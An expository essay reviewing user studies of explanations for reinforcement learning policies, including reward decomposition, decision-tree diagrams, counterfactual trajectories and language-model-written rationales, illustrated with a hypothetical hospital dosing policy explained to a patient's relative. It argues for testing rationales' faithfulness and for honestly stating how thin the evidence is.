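People can only accept or reject a goal if they know what it is. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal it. They trained four versions of a program that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each rewarded for something different: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life quickly. They then showed explanations of the program's decisions to 100 people recruited online, who had to pick the right goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

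| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the program's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the program expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the videos helped with all four goals. The expected rewards helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, because it was the only goal with negative rewards. Participants felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although their answers after reading it were about as accurate as guesses. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

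Some participants found the instructions confusing, and each answered only four questions per explanation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the gap between confidence and accuracy is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people how they feel about an explanation. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, reports average ratings between 4.00 and 4.75 for statements about understanding and trust, and concludes from these ratings that its explanations were highly effective.

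The developers of a treatment policy chose its reward, so they can simply tell the daughter what it is. If the reward has several parts, they can also show how much each part contributes to a recommendation. This is called reward decomposition. The learner estimates a separate action-value function for each type of reward c, and the total is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the hospital's developers had given 1 point for survival and subtracted half a point for permanent kidney damage, which affected 2 of the 5 low-dose patients and 19 of the 95 high-dose patients. The low dose would score 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and the high dose 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If the daughter thought kidney damage should count twice as much, both doses would score 0.40 and the program would have no reason to prefer the low dose. A bar chart that breaks down these scores would look equally reliable for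 both doses, although the low-dose bars come from only five patients. The chart also can't show anything the developers left out of the reward, so for the AI Clinician, which is rewarded only for survival, it would have a single bar.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken a course in artificial intelligence. The participants watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects. One group saw reward bars, another saliency maps, a third both and a fourth neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the program's choice before seeing that choice and any explanation of it. At the end, they described how the program made decisions.

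People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Across all four groups, those who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who didn't, while the benefit of saliency maps could have been due to chance.

Participants' predictions did not improve with practice, and in three of the 14 decisions the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants with both said there was too much information, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined. A relative is most likely to want an explanation when a choice seems counterintuitive, but no group did better than guessing on such choices, for example when the program attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies.

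Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw. The program predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, although it never made such an attack when it had another option. It had learned these predictions while still making random moves, some of which hit friendly targets. Non-experts can therefore sometimes find a technical error, but about 54 others who saw the same bars did not mention this one.

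### Comparing the alternatives

The daughter's most likely question is why her mother should not get the usual dose. PolicyExplainer, a program that Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022) presented in *Why? Why not? When?*, answers questions of this kind with diagrams. It first fits a decision tree to the policy, then uses the tree in three ways:

- **Why this action?** It shows the conditions on the path that leads to the action.
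- **Why not another action?** It finds the most similar state in which the policy would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
- **When does the policy take this action?** It shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

The trees agreed with the policies in at least 99% of states. This was possible because the researchers, unlike a hospital, knew every state in their test problems, the largest of which had 10,368 states.

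Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared the diagrams with text explanations. On average, they understood "why" answers in 40 seconds with diagrams and 98 with text, and "why not" answers in 59 and 87 seconds. For "when" answers, both took about 56 seconds. The averages for text leave out several attempts that participants abandoned because the explanations were too long. All ten preferred the diagrams, which also received higher ratings for trust.

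The study's text explanations came from an older method that listed every condition in long sentences, so the results don't show that diagrams are better than well-written text. The study also didn't include a faulty policy, so nobody knows whether the extra trust was justified. In one problem, the researchers deliberately trained a robot that could carry two boxes to be cautious, so it always delivered the first box before picking up the second. PolicyExplainer showed that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing, which describes the rule but doesn't show whether the rule is sensible.

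Three HIV researchers also tried the system on a drug treatment problem and found it easy to use. One suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values, which would also be more useful to a patient.

In the hospital example, PolicyExplainer would answer "Why the low dose?" with "Because the patient is severely ill." It could not answer "Why not the high dose?" because the policy never recommends that dose and there is no similar state to show. The daughter needs to know how earlier patients did on each dose.

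### Knowing where the evidence stops

People who see a policy do well in familiar situations may expect too much of it in others. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to prevent this by showing people how a policy behaves in unfamiliar ones. Their program had learned to reach a goal from one room of a simulated four-room building, and usually failed when it started in a different room. To produce a counterfactual trajectory, they had a second policy steer the program somewhere it would not normally go, then let the original policy take over.

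Participants recruited online each watched ten videos, which showed either random examples, moments that the program treated as critical, or counterfactual trajectories. Some then saw the program in a new starting room and chose which of three videos showed what it would do next. The others predicted whether it would reach the goal.

| Videos | Chose the right continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
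|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical moments | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

Counterfactual trajectories helped significantly only in the first task, and even then the result was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The other videos misled people because they showed the program starting in the room where it usually succeeded, and one of the wrong answers showed it succeeding again. In the second task, each policy could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

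Frost and colleagues noticed informally that many participants seemed to assume that a program that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. This would explain why so few people chose the right continuation after watching only successes. They also noticed that many participants seemed to expect a policy to do the same thing every time, although some policies choose actions at random according to fixed probabilities.

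People can easily make the same mistake about the hospital's policy, which agrees with doctors in most cases only because most patients are mildly ill. Developers can't try the policy on real patients to show the daughter what it would do, but they can tell her which patients the evidence comes from and how many were as ill as her mother.

People can accept explanations that admit uncertainty. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations of how several agents would divide search and rescue tasks. When the explanations included uncertainty and showed which tasks depended on others, participants answered more prediction questions correctly and rated the explanations higher, despite their greater complexity. The uncertainty was about what the agents would do, so the result may not apply to uncertainty about whether a treatment works.

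### Rationales written by a language model

A language model can turn a recommendation into a few sentences that anyone can read. Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, built a system that does this for clinicians. It chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both, and then produces a rationale:

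1. It combines the patient's state with the chosen treatment to form a search query.
2. It uses the query to find relevant passages in a collection of expert texts about sepsis.
3. It inserts the passages into a prompt, and a language model writes a reason for the treatment.

One sample rationale attributes a vasopressor recommendation to persistent low blood pressure and raised lactate, a sign that tissues are getting too little oxygen. These are sound medical reasons for giving the drug, but they may not be why the system recommended it. The language model receives the patient's state, the treatment and the passages, but not the policy's value estimates or the records behind them. The recommendation may not even have come from the reinforcement learning policy, because two other models can override it if they assign a high enough probability to fluids or vasopressors. The prompt, as described,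 doesn't specify which model the recommendation came from.

The paper also lists the variables that mattered most to a model trained to predict the treatments in the data. Ethnicity ranks sixth, above systolic blood pressure. Lactate is not on the list, though both published sample rationales mention it. The ranking describes the model's predictions overall, not what influenced a particular one. But a patient would probably want to know if ethnicity affected her treatment, and a language model looking for a good medical reason is unlikely to mention it.

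The rationale also omits the policy's goal. The policy's reward subtracts 1 point if the patient dies within the next 48 hours and adds up to 0.8 points for acceptable blood pressure, oxygen and lactate. A relative could understand this and might ask about survival beyond 48 hours. Kumar, Saran and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound, but they give only two examples and report no test with clinicians or patients.

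People may take a description of behaviour for an account of its causes. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a language model to summarise 50 recorded runs of a program that unlocks doors in a simple grid. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a video of important moments. One explained that the program sometimes turned unexpectedly and that they could find the reason in the summary. But the language model was given only the program's observations and actions, so any reason in the summary was a guess. When participants had to pick out the program that matched a summary, those given text did not do significantly better than those given video, though they were significantly more confident for one of the three programs.

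### Testing a rationale

If a rationale describes what caused a decision, it should change when the cause changes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested this with two policies for a search and rescue game. One clears rubble as soon as it finds any, and the other explores every room first. The researchers chose moments when both policies would take the same action, and asked GPT-4, a language model, to explain it. The table shows how often it identified the right strategy in 20 cases per policy:

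| What GPT-4 received about the policy | Clears rubble first | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| The path through a decision tree fitted to the policy | 90% | 90% |
| Examples of the policy's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% |

When GPT-4 was not given the decision path, its explanations relied on the assumption that a rescuer would clear rubble. They looked fairly good when the policy happened to do that and were always wrong when it didn't. A language model that explains medical advice may likewise use standard medical reasoning, whether or not the policy follows it. Its explanations would then be least reliable for surprising recommendations.

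The sepsis system would fail this test, because its language model would receive the same information if developers replaced the policy with one that chose the same treatment for a different reason. The model's text could still vary by chance. The paper gives the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, as 4.7. A word that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely at 4.7. Unless the figure is a misprint, the system could give different reasons for the same decision each time someone asks.

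Developers can also keep the policy and change its inputs. If the rationale includes low blood pressure, they can raise the blood pressure in a copy of the record and see whether the recommendation changes. They should also change inputs missing from the rationale, such as ethnicity or the ward. If the hospital's policy switches to another dose when only the ward changes, the rationale "because she is severely ill" is incomplete. An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret, because another measurement may be enough to produce it. Some edited records will also describe patients who could not exist.

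In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) applied the same idea to saliency maps for Atari games. They treated each claim based on a map as a hypothesis and tested it by altering the game. They concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. A language model's rationale should also be treated as a hypothesis and tested.

A further test is to ask the language model to justify the opposite treatment for the same patient. If it writes an equally convincing rationale for the high dose, its rationale for the low dose is no evidence that the low dose is right.

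Non-experts can't be expected to check explanations for errors. Zhang and colleagues showed explanations to 29 university students, who predicted the program's next action much more accurately with explanations based on the decision path than with those based on examples of states and actions. But the students did not significantly prefer the explanations that helped them predict better. Some said in interviews that an explanation did not fit the program's strategy, yet they liked it as much or more. The researchers also found no significant link between the statements that were false and those that participants marked as false. The study is too small to prove that people can't spot errors, but it gives developers no reason to rely on them to do so.

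### Two explanations of the same advice

A rationale could pass all these tests and still omit what the daughter most needs to know. It could correctly say that the policy recommends the low dose because her mother is severely ill, without mentioning how little evidence there is. Someone at the hospital could tell her this instead:

> "Doctors here usually give patients as ill as your mother a high dose of this drug. A computer program that compared past patients suggests a low dose. That advice rests on only five patients as ill as your mother who got the low dose, four of whom survived. Of the 95 who got the high dose, 57 survived, or about six in ten. Five patients are too few to tell us which dose is better, and we don't know why their doctors chose the low dose. Those patients may already have been getting better. The program looks only at survival, not at side effects or how well people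 recover. Her doctors are not changing her dose because of this advice. We would like to know what matters most to her, and whether she has ever had a bad reaction to a drug."

A more persuasive version could use the same records:

> "Our system has analysed 1,000 patients with your mother's illness. Among those as ill as she is, 80% survived on the low dose, compared with 60% on the high dose. The system therefore recommends the low dose for her."

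Every number in the second version is correct. But "80%" could describe five patients or 5,000, and the mention of 1,000 patients suggests that the percentage comes from many patients. The daughter would reasonably conclude that doctors who give her mother the high dose are taking a needless risk. She would not know to ask about the five patients.

Vague words can also mislead non-experts. The sepsis system labels a group of patients "low risk" if up to 40% of them died, although the groups that received the label had much lower death rates. A count such as "four of the five patients survived" is harder to misread.

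The hospital could test both versions on people who don't have a relative in intensive care. If asked which they prefer, they would probably choose the second, because it is shorter and sounds more certain. It would be more useful to ask them how many patients received the low dose, whether the high dose might still be better, and what the program leaves out. If people who read the first version still believe that the low dose is clearly better, the hospital needs to rewrite it.
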